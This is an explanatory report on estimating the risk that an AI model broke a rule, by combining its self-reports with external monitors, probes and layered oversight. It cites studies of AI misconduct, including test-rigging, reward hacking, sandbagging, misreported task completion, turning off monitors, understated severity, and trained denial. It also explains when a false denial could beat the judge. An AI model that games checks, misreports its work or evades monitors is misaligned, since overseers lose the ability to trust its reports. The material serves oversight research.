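# Combining an AI model's self-reports with external monitors into a single risk estimate

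## The two sources and what a good risk estimate is

AI models now do long tasks, such as repairing a large program or running a set of experiments, and they sometimes break rules along the way. A model may rig a test so that faulty code appears to pass, or describe results from a program it never ran. The people responsible for the work want to know how likely it is that the model broke a rule during each finished task. That probability, given all the evidence, is a risk estimate. The evidence comes from two main sources. A self-report is the model's answer when asked about its own conduct, given as a yes or no, a severity level or a probability. An external monitor is a separate system that scores the same conduct using the model's outputs, its written reasoning or its internal activations (the numbers a network computes while producing an answer). An admission is a self-report that the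 model broke the rule, and a denial is a self-report that it did not. A flag is a monitor score above the monitor's alarm threshold.

### Access and independence

Even when a monitor already exists, asking the model can be useful because the model may have access to information the monitor lacks. Some misconduct leaves little trace in a transcript. Deception, for example, depends on a gap between what a model states and what it believes, and *Just Ask Jev* (Guo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) points out that a detector with access only to the response may lack the information that defines the failure. The model is better placed to report it, at least in principle. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, calls this idea the "privileged access hypothesis", according to which a model under suitable questioning can draw on internal variables and intermediate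 computations that nobody can reliably recover from its behaviour alone.

The best recent support comes from *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026). The researchers trained a second role into one language model, Qwen3.6-27B. This "observer" answers questions about what the model's ordinary assistant role did or would do. They compared it with other methods on five evaluations outside its training, including lying under pressure and reward hacking (gaming the test instead of doing the job). They scored each method by AUROC, the chance that it rates a random bad case higher than a random good one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The observer averaged 0.907, while a more capable outside model reading the transcript averaged 0.828. Two larger outside models trained on the same data as the observer reached only 0.684 and 0.647, so the training data alone is unlikely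 to explain the observer's lead. But asking the assistant directly gave 0.776, worse than the outside monitor, so a model's access to information about itself helps only to the extent that its answers reflect that information. The study covers a single model and includes just 40 cases of reward hacking.

The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the evidence on access mixed. In one experiment, a model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model that had learned from the same record. In another, models' judgments about grammar tracked their own internal probabilities no better than other models' judgments did. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) repeated the first kind of test with two small models, training each on facts about itself and about the other, and the models predicted each other's behaviour as well as their own. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort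 and Pawar (2026) asked models how often they would cave to pressure, misuse a tool or lie. The answers correlated with measured behaviour at only 0.04. Even when the models could read the exact test items, a model's own answers predicted its behaviour less well (0.24) than the answers other models gave about themselves (0.35). These results show that access can't be assumed, but they mostly concern predicted conduct. They do not settle how much a report on past conduct is worth, because a model questioned after a task can draw on the record of that task.

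Self-reports can also be biased in the model's favour. Blandfort and Pawar found that models put their own rate of harmful behaviours 0.15 lower, on a scale from 0 to 1, than the rate they gave for capable AI agents in general. This was the only robust effect they found for first-person questions. Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Monitorability Disposition in Large Reasoning Models*, also saw models play down the severity of what they reported. A separate monitor's chief merit is that it is independent of the model whose work it judges. Its weakness is a narrower view. Golchin and Wetter note that sessions can run to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), and that a violation often looks much like a legitimate step. It is worth having both sources because they tend to go wrong for different reasons.

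### The event, the time window and the base rate

Neither source can yield a useful probability until someone defines the event it refers to. "Did the model misbehave?" is too vague to have one. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) describes an early example from meteorology. In 1884 J. P. Finley of the US Army Signal Corps published the results of his experimental tornado forecasts. He counted a forecast of a tornado as correct only if the path of a funnel-shaped cloud lay clearly within the named district during the forecast period, usually eight hours. Of his 2,803 forecasts, 96.6% were correct. Two months later G. K. Gilbert pointed out that a forecaster who predicted "no tornado" every time would have been correct 98.2% of the time. Tornadoes had occurred in only 51 cases (1.8%), and when an event is that rare, the percentage of correct forecasts mostly reflects its rarity.

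The event needs to be defined with the same care when it concerns a model's conduct, because the choice of event can reverse the conclusion about a monitor. Guo and colleagues gave their monitor the correct answers to a set of questions used to test sycophancy, the habit of deferring to the user's beliefs. The monitor's AUROC rose from 0.540 to 0.941 against the benchmark's official labels, which in effect recorded whether the model's answer was wrong. On the same transcripts, its AUROC fell from 0.712 to 0.288 when the event was whether the answer had moved towards the user's suggestion.

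The time window matters because a 2% risk per task becomes a risk of about 64% that at least one task in fifty goes wrong, if the tasks are independent. Someone who hears "2%" without "per task" may act on the wrong figure. The base rate is how often the event occurs, regardless of what any report or score shows. It is the starting estimate, which later evidence raises or lowers.

This report uses one invented example throughout. A company gives a model 10,000 tasks. The event is the model breaking a stated rule between receiving a task and delivering the result. It happens in 200 tasks, a base rate of 2%. We call those tasks bad and the other 9,800 good. A monitor scores every task, and after each one somebody asks the model whether it broke the rule.

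| | Of 200 bad tasks | Of 9,800 good tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor flags | 140 (70%) | 490 (5%) |
| Model admits | 80 (40%) | 98 (1%) |

The model admits less often than the monitor flags, but it raises far fewer false alarms. The rules for combining the two sources deal with how they overlap on the same tasks, such as a flag with an admission or a flag with a denial. The monitor alone is enough to show how the arithmetic works.

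### From a flag to a probability

The monitor's true-positive rate is the share of bad tasks that it flags, here 70%. Its false-positive rate is the share of good tasks that it flags, here 5%. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), a test of monitors built from language models, reports a false alarm rate and a miss rate, which is the share of bad tasks that the monitor fails to flag and would be 30% here.

The risk after a flag is the probability that a flagged task is bad, which is different from the 70% probability that a bad task is flagged. The monitor raises 140 + 490 = 630 flags, and 140 of them fall on bad tasks, so the risk after a flag is 140/630, or 22.2%. Of the 9,370 tasks without a flag, 60 are bad, a risk of 0.64%. Most flags are false alarms because good tasks outnumber bad ones by 49 to 1, so even a low false-alarm rate produces more flags than a high detection rate does.

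The same calculation is easier to extend when it runs on odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not occur, so a base rate of 2% is odds of 0.02/0.98, or 1 to 49. The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is how much more probable that evidence is when the event happened than when it did not. Doctors use both in diagnosis, and *Likelihood ratios of quantitative laboratory results in medical diagnosis* gives the rule, a form of Bayes' theorem:

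odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

A flag has a likelihood ratio of 0.70/0.05 = 14. Odds of 1 to 49 become 14 to 49, and 14/(14 + 49) is again 22.2%. The absence of a flag has a ratio of 0.30/0.95, about 0.32, which lowers the risk to 0.64%. The odds form separates the monitor's likelihood ratios from the base rate of the setting, and we need both to turn a flag into a probability. If the same monitor, with the same two rates, watches work in which one task in five is bad, the starting odds are 1 to 4, the odds after a flag are 14 to 4, and the risk is 78%.

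Monitors often give a graded score, and reducing it to above or below a threshold loses information. Each score can have its own likelihood ratio instead. In a medical example from *The likelihood ratio and its graphical representation*, a fasting blood sugar of exactly 98 mg/dL is 2.68 times as likely in a person with diabetes as in a healthy one. If 10% of the population has diabetes, that reading raises a person's risk to about 23%. We can use a monitor's score of 0.8 the same way if we know how often bad and good tasks receive it.

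The AUROC summarizes all such scores in one number. *Methods of determining optimal cut-point of diagnostic biomarkers* describes it as the probability that a random patient with the disease has a higher test value than a random healthy person. For a monitor that only flags or stays silent, pairs with the same result count as half. When a random bad task is paired with a random good one, the monitor flags only the bad task in 0.70 × 0.95 = 66.5% of pairs and gives both tasks the same result in 32%, so the AUROC is 0.665 + 0.32/2 = 0.825.

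That AUROC would be the same at any base rate, because it compares bad tasks with good ones regardless of how many there are of each. It also depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score would leave it unchanged but make any probability read off the scores wrong. Guo and colleagues tested Jev, a commercial model trained to return calibrated probabilities, on dozens of benchmarks for alignment failures. Jev ranked cases well, with a median AUROC of 0.905, but its average stated probability differed from the actual frequency of failures by a median of 0.125. If the base rate were 0.02, an error of that size would be about six times the base rate.

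### Scoring the estimate

A source is calibrated when its stated probabilities match what happens. In the example that Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, use, the event should occur in about 80% of the cases that received a probability of 0.80. To judge calibration and the power to tell cases apart together, the usual tool is the score that Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed for weather forecasts. Brier's worry was that forecasters "play the system", announcing something other than what they expect because the scoring rewards it. The remedy was to penalise the squared distance between forecast and outcome. If p is the stated probability for a task and y is 1 when the event happened and 0 when it did not, the Brier score B is the average of (p − y)² over all N tasks. Lower is better. (Brier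 summed over both possible outcomes, which doubles the figure.)

Suppose the event occurs with frequency f among tasks that all receive the same stated probability p. The average penalty on those tasks works out as

(p − f)² + f(1 − f)

The second part is out of the forecaster's hands once the tasks are in that group, and the first is smallest when p equals f. Hence the honest probability earns the best expected score, a property that statisticians call being proper. The same expression leads to the decomposition that the meteorologist Allan Murphy published in 1973. Sort the tasks into groups by stated probability, so that group k has nₖ tasks, stated probability pₖ and event frequency fₖ, and write b for the base rate. Averaging the penalty over the groups gives

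B = Σ (nₖ/N)(pₖ − fₖ)² − Σ (nₖ/N)(fₖ − b)² + b(1 − b)

or, in words, calibration error minus resolution plus base-rate variance. Calibration error is the average squared gap between what the source states and what happens. Resolution measures how far the source separates tasks with different event frequencies, and since it carries a minus sign, more of it improves the score. Base-rate variance belongs to the problem and is the same for every forecaster.

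Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, explains the terms through recalibration, which replaces each probability the source states with how often the event occurred when the source stated it. The calibration error is exactly the amount by which recalibration improves the score, and the resolution is exactly the amount by which the recalibrated source then beats a constant forecast of the base rate. Dimitriadis and colleagues warn that the formula, which is exact when the source uses a limited set of values, is no longer exact when forecasts vary continuously and the analyst sorts them into bins.

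A forecaster who gives every task a risk of 2%, without looking at any evidence, has zero calibration error if the event occurs in 2% of the tasks. The resolution is also zero, because there is only one group, so the score equals the base-rate variance, 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0196. This forecaster is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide which tasks to inspect. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, makes the general point that the long-run frequency is always a reliable forecast but hardly informative. It therefore serves as a baseline that other forecasts should beat. In Brier's example, it rained on three out of ten occasions. A constant forecast of 30% would have scored 0.42 on the doubled scale, and the actual forecasts scored 0.19.

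For the monitor in the running example there are two groups, 6.3% of tasks with a flag and 93.7% without. Its resolution is

0.063 × (0.2222 − 0.02)² + 0.937 × (0.0064 − 0.02)² ≈ 0.0027

Almost all of this comes from the flagged tasks. The base-rate variance is 0.0196, so the monitor removes about 14% of the error that a constant forecast leaves. How much of that benefit remains depends on how one uses the flags.

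| Stated risk | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% for every task | 0 | 0 | 0.0196 |
| 0% for every task | 0.0004 | 0 | 0.0200 |
| 100% after a flag, 0% otherwise | 0.0381 | 0.0027 | 0.0550 |
| 22.2% after a flag, 0.64% otherwise | 0 | 0.0027 | 0.0169 |

Somebody who treats each flag as proof scores 0.0550, nearly three times as bad as the forecaster who looked at nothing. Finley had the same problem. Read as plain verdicts, the monitor's flags and silences are right on 94.5% of tasks, while always answering "no violation" is right on 98%. Yet the third row has the same resolution as the fourth. The two rows differ only in calibration error, which anyone who knows the true frequencies can remove with arithmetic.

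Resolution is a summary and can hide differences that matter to a decision. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026), a study of people learning to judge images of blood cells, notes that two sets of judgments with identical resolution may call for opposite decisions, depending on the risk at which one intervenes. For example, a second monitor might flag only 100 of the 10,000 tasks, of which 54 are bad. Its resolution would also be about 0.0027. If the company inspects any task with a risk above 50%, it inspects 100 tasks with this monitor and none with the original. If it inspects any task with a risk above 10%, it inspects 140 bad tasks with the original monitor and 54 with the new one.

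Recalibrating either monitor cannot separate tasks that it has put in the same group. The original monitor leaves 9,370 tasks unflagged, 60 of them bad, and all 9,370 get the same risk estimate of 0.64%. Telling the bad tasks from the rest requires evidence that the monitor does not have, and the model's own answer might supply some of it.

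## Getting a self-report and measuring what it is worth

In the running example, the model admits 40% of the bad tasks and 1% of the good ones, so an admission has a likelihood ratio of 40 and raises the risk from 2% to 45%, about twice the risk after a flag. A denial has a likelihood ratio of 0.60/0.99, or about 0.61, and lowers the risk only to 1.2%, because the model also denies 60% of the bad tasks.

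The usefulness of a yes-or-no answer depends on two rates. The admission rate is how often the model admits to breaking the rule when it did, and the false-admission rate is how often it admits to breaking the rule when it didn't. Both rates change with how the model is questioned, and some methods that raise the admission rate also raise the false-admission rate.

### When to ask, and in what form

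A model can report while it works or after it has finished. A report during the task may come early enough to prevent harm, but it covers only what the model has done so far. A model with nothing to report at step 50 may break the rule at step 60. The company's event covers the whole period until the model delivers its result, so the company has to ask afterwards.

Asking before the task is a poor substitute for asking during or after it, because models predict their own behaviour badly. Blandfort and Pawar trained models on records of the models' behaviour, but the predictions the models learned did not transfer broadly, and the training also changed the behaviour being predicted. It is less clear how much the choice between asking during the task and asking after it affects the two rates, because the main experiments on each used different models and different kinds of misbehaviour.

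Asking the model for a probability instead of a yes or no can also separate riskier denials from safer ones. Suppose the model had given a probability for each of the 9,822 tasks it denied, with "10%" for 500 of them and "1%" for the rest, and that 50 of the 500 were bad. The risk would then be 10% in the first group and 0.75% in the second, so the company would know to check the 500 first. This works only if the model tends to give higher probabilities to tasks that are more likely to be bad, so an answer of "1%" every time is no more informative than a denial.

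In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of asking models whether they had lied. They recorded what models stated in a neutral setting, pressured them until some contradicted those statements, and then showed each model the conversation. One prompt asked "Did you lie?" and allowed the answers A or B. Another asked whether "the assistant" had lied, on a scale from 1 to 100. With simple prompts, Qwen3-235B, a large model, distinguished lies from truthful answers almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99. Gemma-3-27B ranged from 0.46 to 0.80, depending on the kind of lie and the prompt, and smaller models did little better than chance.

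Questions about "the assistant" worked better than questions about "you" at every size. Hopkins and colleagues suggest that a model playing a role avoids breaking character, and that using the third person gets around this. The third-person answers were also scores instead of letters, so the wording may not explain the whole gap. A model that judges "the assistant" from a transcript also does much the same job as an external monitor, so it may miss the same things.

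When asked directly, a model can admit to things it never did. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) asked an ordinary version of Llama 3.3 70B yes-or-no questions about hidden goals, training to conceal things and gaming evaluations. Nobody had trained it to do any of this, but it answered yes to between 17% and 27% of the questions, depending on the question set. This model is weak by current standards, so better models may do much better. But with a false-admission rate of 20%, the company would get 1,960 false admissions, and the risk after an admission would be only 9%, even if the model also admitted every bad task.

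### Optional, required and rewarded reports

The company in the example asks the model for a report every time. It could instead rely on the model to report without being asked, and Golchin and Wetter measured how often models do this. They tested four reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer: DeepSeek-V4-Pro, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.6. Each model had tools to open or close a channel to an AI monitor or a human one. To open a channel, the model had to fill in a form giving the type of misbehaviour, its severity (low, medium or high), a reason, an exact quotation as evidence, a summary, and why it had chosen this monitor over the other.

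The researchers used 50 cases for each of three kinds of misbehaviour. To test for sycophancy, they planted a hint in a mathematics or science problem and checked whether it swayed the answer. To test for reward hacking, they used the same problems but made the hint look like leaked material. To test for bias, they asked for advice, such as how to invest money, and supplied notes about the user that included one demographic attribute, such as age. They counted it as misbehaviour if the model tailored its advice to that attribute.

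GPT-5 read each complete session, including the model's reasoning, and judged whether misbehaviour had occurred and how severe it was. All the results treat its verdict as the truth, so any mistake by GPT-5 looks like a mistake by the model. For the bias cases, GPT-5 was instructed to assume that the attribute had played a part if the advice fitted it suspiciously well, which may have inflated the number of cases counted as misbehaviour.

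The researchers then varied how hard they pushed the models to use the tools.

| Instruction to the model | Reports as a share of bad cases |
|---|---|
| Using the tools is optional, with no reward or penalty | about 16% |
| The model must use at least one tool | about 87% |
| The model's final evaluation depends on using at least one tool | about 147% |

These percentages are the number of reports divided by the number of bad cases. They are not admission rates, as the last figure shows, because some of the reports are on cases that GPT-5 had cleared. By the same measure, the model in the running example would score (80 + 98)/200 = 89%, although it admits only 40% of its bad tasks. Pressure clearly produced more reports, but we can't tell from the averages alone how many of the extra ones were correct.

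For gpt-oss-120b, we can at least set an upper limit on the likelihood ratio of its reports. When it had to use a tool, it reported misbehaviour in about 72% of cases, but only about 57% were bad. Even if it reported every bad case, the other 15 percentage points must have come from the 43% that were good, so it reported at least a third of the good cases. The likelihood ratio was therefore at most about 3, compared with 40 for an admission in the running example. The same requirement raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's reporting rate from zero to about 22% when it had two monitors to choose from.

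Part of the reason is that models could meet the requirement without reporting anything, because turning a monitor off also counted as using a tool. They did so 294 times, and in all but one case they were required to use a tool or rewarded for using one. In 83% of these runs, turning a monitor off was the only tool call. The models' stated reason was always that they had found no misbehaviour, so these calls amount to denials. But GPT-5 rated 80% of the bias cases with such a call as medium or high severity, compared with 66% of all bias cases. This difference in odds gives a likelihood ratio of about 2 in favour of serious misbehaviour, whereas a denial should be evidence against it. The figures pool four models, and the ones that turned monitors off most may have been more biased.

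The severity field was almost useless. GPT-5 rated 478 of the reported cases as medium or high, but the models rated 474 of them as low, and only one report matched GPT-5's rating. The models did report serious cases under the wrong label, so a company that inspects every reported task would still have found them. Golchin and Wetter's statement that models never report high-severity misbehaviour is easy to misread as meaning that these cases went unreported.

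The form defined "low" as misbehaviour in the model's thoughts or actions that did not affect its output. A model that reports midway through a task may not have produced its output yet, so "low" could have been accurate at the time, whereas GPT-5 rated the finished session. This difference in timing may explain some of the 474 mismatches, but probably not all, because the models also played down severity when explaining why a human monitor was unnecessary.

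Models were much better at naming the type of misbehaviour. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6 labelled every reported sycophancy case and about 95–99% of reward hacking cases correctly. DeepSeek-V4-Flash labelled about 81–87% of each type correctly. But gpt-oss-120b mislabelled most of its reward hacking as sycophancy, getting only 32% right with two monitors and 42% with four. Bias was the hardest type to label. Models got between 50% and 78% of bias cases right and mislabelled nearly all the rest as sycophancy. This confusion is understandable, because tailoring advice to a user's age can look like an attempt to please.

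Reporting also depended on who received the report. Most models chose the AI monitor over the human one and gave efficiency as the reason, although nothing in the tool descriptions suggested it was more efficient. When the researchers also offered a junior, a senior and a lead human reviewer, the junior one got many reports, the senior one far fewer and the lead almost none. Models may be less likely to report to a strict reviewer, but they always had a milder option, so the experiment does not show what they would do if the strict reviewer were the only one. In another test, the researchers blocked the first two calls to whichever tool a model chose first. With two monitors, models most often tried the AI monitor and then the human one, doing so in 42% of runs.

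### Training a model to admit

Training can also raise the admission rate. *Spilling the Beans* (Li, Phuong and Tan, 2026) did this by training GPT-4.1 on only 770 short dialogues built from 385 factual questions. Each question appeared twice, once with a correct answer and once with a false one. A user then asked whether the answer was true, and the reply was always honest. The training covered both the answers and the replies, so the model learned to make mistakes and then admit them.

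They tested the result on four much longer tasks in which the model's instructions contained a hidden objective and an order to keep it secret. For example, a travel assistant had to book expensive flights on one airline, and a tutor had to get the user's email address. In control runs, the model had only the ordinary task. Afterwards, they asked the model to choose between two statements, such as "I have hidden goals beyond helping the user" and its opposite. Before training, the model never admitted a hidden goal in reply to this question, and its F1 score was 0. After training, its score was 0.98.

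F1 combines precision, the share of admissions that are correct, with recall, which is another name for the admission rate. It is their harmonic mean, an average that stays low if either of them is low. In terms of counts,

F1 = 2 × correct admissions / (2 × correct admissions + false admissions + missed cases)

The F1 formula leaves out correct denials, so F1 depends on the mix of good and bad cases. Li and colleagues used equal numbers of each. They report a false-admission rate of 0–1% in the text, but their detailed counts show 22 and 21 false admissions in 200 trials each on two of the four tasks. Those counts match a second wording of the question, which had an F1 of 0.96. Over all four tasks, the model admitted to a hidden objective in 779 of the 800 trials that had one (97.4%) and in 43 of the 800 that didn't (5.4%). If both rates held in the running example, where only 2% of tasks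 are bad, F1 would drop from 0.96 to 0.42 because most admissions would be false.

The result is also limited because the correct answer depended on whether the model had received a hidden objective, not on whether it carried that objective out. The model's success rate ranged from 45% to 100% by task, so someone who wants to know whether a rule was actually broken would have to count some of the correct admissions as false. The model could also repeat the objective from its prompt, whereas Li and colleagues caution that a model may be unable to put into words a goal it acquired through training.

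Some of the gain may have come from the model becoming less obedient to the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions. The system prompt told the model to keep the secret, so a model that follows such instructions less often will admit more even if it is no more honest. After training, the model followed the system prompt 61% of the time when it conflicted with the user, down from 72%. Li and colleagues think this probably contributed to the gain but was not the main cause.

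The scores depended heavily on how the question was worded. Two questions about compliance gave F1 scores of 0.89 and 0.81, while two about harm and safety gave only 0.32 and 0.55. One reason is that some of the objectives were not clearly harmful. Booking an overpriced flight breaks the user's trust and wastes money, but a model that denies causing harm may be right. Li and colleagues also suspect that earlier training makes models reluctant to apply words like "harmful" to themselves. For the company, "Did you break this rule?" is likely to be a better question than "Did you do any harm?", because it asks about a specific event.

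In a 2026 follow-up, Chaurasia, Tan and Li found that the original recipe, which teaches the model to make mistakes, left it wrong on 43% of factual questions that it had previously answered correctly. To avoid this, they tried two new training sets, one with false answers that the model would never give and one with mistakes it really makes. The model got 48% of the facts wrong after training on the first set and 11% after training on the second, close to the untrained model's 9%. But the second set was less effective at getting the model to admit mistakes when instructions told it to defend a wrong answer and hide the error. Under those instructions, the model trained on the first set said its answer was wrong 48 percentage points more often when it was wrong than when it was right. With the second set the gap was 5 points, no better than with no training. The researchers tested two explanations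 for this difference and found support for neither.

Developers can avoid this drawback by leaving the working model unchanged and training a copy to answer questions about the working model's transcripts. Li and colleagues also tested this approach, and F1 on the main question fell only from 0.98 to 0.90. The copy was less reliable at reporting the details of the objective, especially when the instructions supplied an innocent cover story.

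Success on one kind of concealment may not carry over to another. All four tasks in the first study had a secret instruction in the prompt. Hopkins and colleagues trained Gemma-3 models to answer "Did you lie?" about a wider range of lies. The AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lies included in training, but reached only 0.70–0.75 on others. Deliberate underperformance (sandbagging) was almost impossible to detect after training on other kinds of lies. A company that trains its model to admit rigging tests therefore can't assume it will admit inventing results at the same rate.

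### Rewarding the confession separately

Li and colleagues supplied the right replies in advance, but nobody has them for most real tasks. In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that a model that can fool the judge of its work is less likely than it seems to fool the judge of its report too. They trained models at OpenAI to follow the main answer with a confession that lists what the answer should have achieved, states whether it did, and notes any uncertainties. A judge model rewards the confession only for honesty. A model that cheated on the task keeps whatever reward the cheating earned, so admitting it carries no penalty.

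Their argument compares the chances of success. Suppose a programming task is so hard that an honest solution has a 10% chance of passing, while a rigged one has a 50% chance of fooling the judge. The model then does better by rigging. When it has to report what it did, a denial might again fool the judge half the time. But the model can also show exactly how it rigged the test, which is much easier than solving the original problem. If the judge accepts that account more than half the time, the model does better by admitting the rigging than by lying. Checking a specific admission is also easier for the judge than searching a whole answer for everything that might be wrong.

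Barak and colleagues tested confessions with a deliberately weak judge. The model had to write a text whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words, and the judge was bad at counting. The model learned to put "(12)" or "(18)" after its sentences regardless of their length, and the judge caught fewer of the failures as training went on. The same judge graded the confessions, yet their accuracy in these failed cases rose to nearly 100%. Accuracy was also high when the model had met the word counts, so the improvement did not come from confessing to failure every time.

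They also checked a newer training run on several kinds of bad behaviour that differed from the training tasks. Another judge sorted the confessions by whether they blamed the bad behaviour for a failure, mentioned it elsewhere, were unsure about it, left it out or denied it. When the model had behaved badly, training made it more likely to state clearly that the behaviour had caused a failure, and less likely to say that it was unsure. When it had not, little changed, since even the untrained model mostly denied the behaviour or did not mention it. Training therefore raised the admission rate with hardly any more false admissions, which is what a user wants.

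The gain might come from greater honesty, or from the model learning to check more carefully when it is unsure whether it broke a rule. Either would improve the two rates, but more careful checking would not help much with a model that had a reason to hide what it found. Barak and colleagues report that dishonest confessions came more often from real confusion about the task than from deliberate misbehaviour, so better checking is a plausible part of the explanation.

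Confessions seemed to get worse on one evaluation, which tested for sandbagging by telling the model that nobody would deploy it if it scored above 50%. The researchers read the apparent failures and found that most were borderline. The model had admitted submitting wrong answers but had not explained that it did so to stay below the threshold. Such a confession counts as an admission if the event is giving wrong answers, whether on purpose or by mistake, but not if the event is deliberately staying below the threshold. The company has to decide which event it is measuring before it counts anything.

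The argument about easy admissions also shows when lying would earn more reward than honesty. Let d be the chance that the judge accepts a false denial and h the chance that it accepts an honest admission. Honesty earns more only when h is greater than d. In the word-count task, h was high because even a poor judge can check one sentence once it is pointed out. If a model instead makes a subtle change to a large program, the judge might notice it only once in a hundred times, so d would be 0.99. If the change is so technical that the judge misunderstands an honest account 5% of the time, h is 0.95 and a denial earns more. The incentive to be honest is therefore weakest for violations that are hard to spot and hard to explain, which an external monitor is also likely to miss.

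A partial confession could be safer still for the model. It might list a few small faults accurately and leave out the serious one, and a judge unaware of the serious fault would see nothing wrong with the list. Developers can reduce this problem by giving the confession judge more information than the task judge has, or by planting known violations. Both help only to the extent that the model behaves the same way on violations nobody planted.

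The argument also assumes that nothing else in training rewards denial. Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models that discuss a hidden behaviour openly in their written reasoning and then deny it in their answers. On 94% of new mathematics questions, one of these models reasoned about underperforming. Knowledge of the behaviour was plainly available to the models, and training had made them deny it.

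A model's self-report can be false without being a lie. In one test by Hopkins and colleagues, a model learned from earlier examples that the answer marked with a star was correct. It then picked a wrong starred answer and gave a plausible explanation that didn't mention the star. Hopkins and colleagues suggest that the part of the process that writes the explanation may have no access to the real cause. If so, no reward for honesty would make the model report the star's influence.

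### Estimating the two rates for each field

A company therefore needs the admission rate and the false-admission rate for its own model, question and event, and can't take them from another study. A single score can't replace the two rates. The model in the running example, for instance, happens to have an F1 of 0.42, which is also what the rates from Li and colleagues' trained model would give on the same 10,000 tasks.

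| | Running example | Rates from Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Admission rate in bad tasks | 40% | 97.4% |
| False-admission rate in good tasks | 1% | 5.4% |
| F1 when 2% of tasks are bad | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Risk after an admission | 45% | 27% |
| Risk after a denial | 1.2% | 0.06% |

The first model's admissions are stronger evidence than the second's, but its denials are much weaker evidence. The company would do better with the first model if it can inspect only a few tasks, but it needs the second if it wants to clear most tasks without inspection, provided the rates carry over.

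Small errors in the false-admission rate can change the risk estimate a lot. If the true rate in the running example were 2% instead of 1%, the risk after an admission would be 29% instead of 45%. Halving the admission rate would have the same effect. The admission rate is harder to measure because bad tasks are rare. A random sample of 500 tasks would contain about ten bad ones, and the model would admit about four of them. By chance, it could easily admit two or six instead, which would suggest an admission rate of 20% or 60%.

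Each field in a report needs its own rates. In Golchin and Wetter's experiment, the severity field had nearly the same value whatever the model had done. The models wrote "low" for 99% of the serious cases they reported and for almost all the minor ones, so the word had a likelihood ratio of about 1, and the field had almost no resolution in the Brier score's sense. The type field on the same form was informative for most models. For example, a report of reward hacking from Kimi K2.6 nearly always meant reward hacking, but a report of sycophancy from gpt-oss-120b could mean either sycophancy or reward hacking.

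A field in a self-report can carry no information because the model lacks it, as with severity before the task is finished, or because the model avoids certain words, as Li and colleagues suspect with "harmful". An informative field may still add little to what an external monitor provides. For example, the planted hints were visible in the prompt, so a monitor that read the prompt could probably have named the type of misbehaviour as well as the model did.

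## Measuring the monitor and finding out what really happened

In the running example, we know that the monitor flags 70% of bad tasks and 5% of good ones. A real company has to measure those rates, which depend on what the monitor reads, how well it judges what it reads, and what kind of violation the model commits.

### What a monitor can read

A model's output is the easiest thing to monitor. It includes the final answer and, if the model works on a computer, the commands it ran and the files it changed. The final answer alone can mislead. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) describes a coding agent, a model that edits software largely on its own, that had to update a set of tests. It deleted a test it had failed to convert, then reported that the conversion was complete. A monitor that read only this report would have judged the task successful. The agent's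 written reasoning mentioned the deleted test, and comparing the files before and after would also have shown the deletion.

A model's written reasoning can plainly reveal misconduct. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes a case in which OpenAI's o3 model noticed that it shared a software library with the program grading its work. It edited the scoring function so that every submission would pass, and wrote in its reasoning that the official scorer would accept the result. Every AI monitor that read the log classified this as reward hacking, as did human reviewers.

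A model's written reasoning is useful evidence only if it includes what drives the model's behaviour. In Hopkins and colleagues' test, the reasoning of the model that followed starred answers did not mention the stars. Developers can also spoil this evidence by penalising a model whenever a monitor flags its reasoning. The model may then learn to leave out the flagged part and behave as before.

A monitor that reads an agent's reasoning can also be misled by it. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and had about 1,300 transcripts to review, many of them millions of tokens long. It delegated much of the reading to AI, at a cost of roughly $400,000. Hall and Thompson quote METR's warning that GPT-5.6 Sol would often "uncritically adopt the perspective" of the agent whose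 transcript it was reviewing. A monitor that does this is partly repeating the agent's own account, so when it flags nothing, it supports the agent's denial less than it seems to.

A monitor can also read a model's internal activations instead of its words. Researchers train a probe, which is a small classifier, on these activations to detect one property. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports that a clear internal signal accompanies reward hacking and that probes can detect it. Such a signal could be present even when the model's answer and reasoning look innocent. But a probe responds to whatever distinguished its training examples, so a probe for rigged tests may miss invented results. Probes also require access to the model's internals, which a company that rents a model over the internet usually lacks.

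*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) compared probes with monitors that read text. Both were used to detect conversations that could lead to significant harm, such as a request for medical advice, rather than misconduct by the model. When the threshold was set to flag 1% of harmless conversations, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes ones and the best text monitor caught 55%. The probe reused activations the model had already computed and needed about a millionth as much additional computation. Adding as few as 32 examples from the setting where the probe would be used improved it noticeably, which suggests that much of its error came from differences between its training examples and real conversations.

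### Monitoring in layers

Because probes use far fewer resources than careful reading, a developer can use them to choose what to read carefully. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system of this general kind for the company's internal traffic. It starts with activation probes (layer 0), followed by a model-based reviewer (layer 1), an investigative agent (layer 2) and an automated investigation (layer 3). People then respond, with the aim of intervening before an incident escalates.

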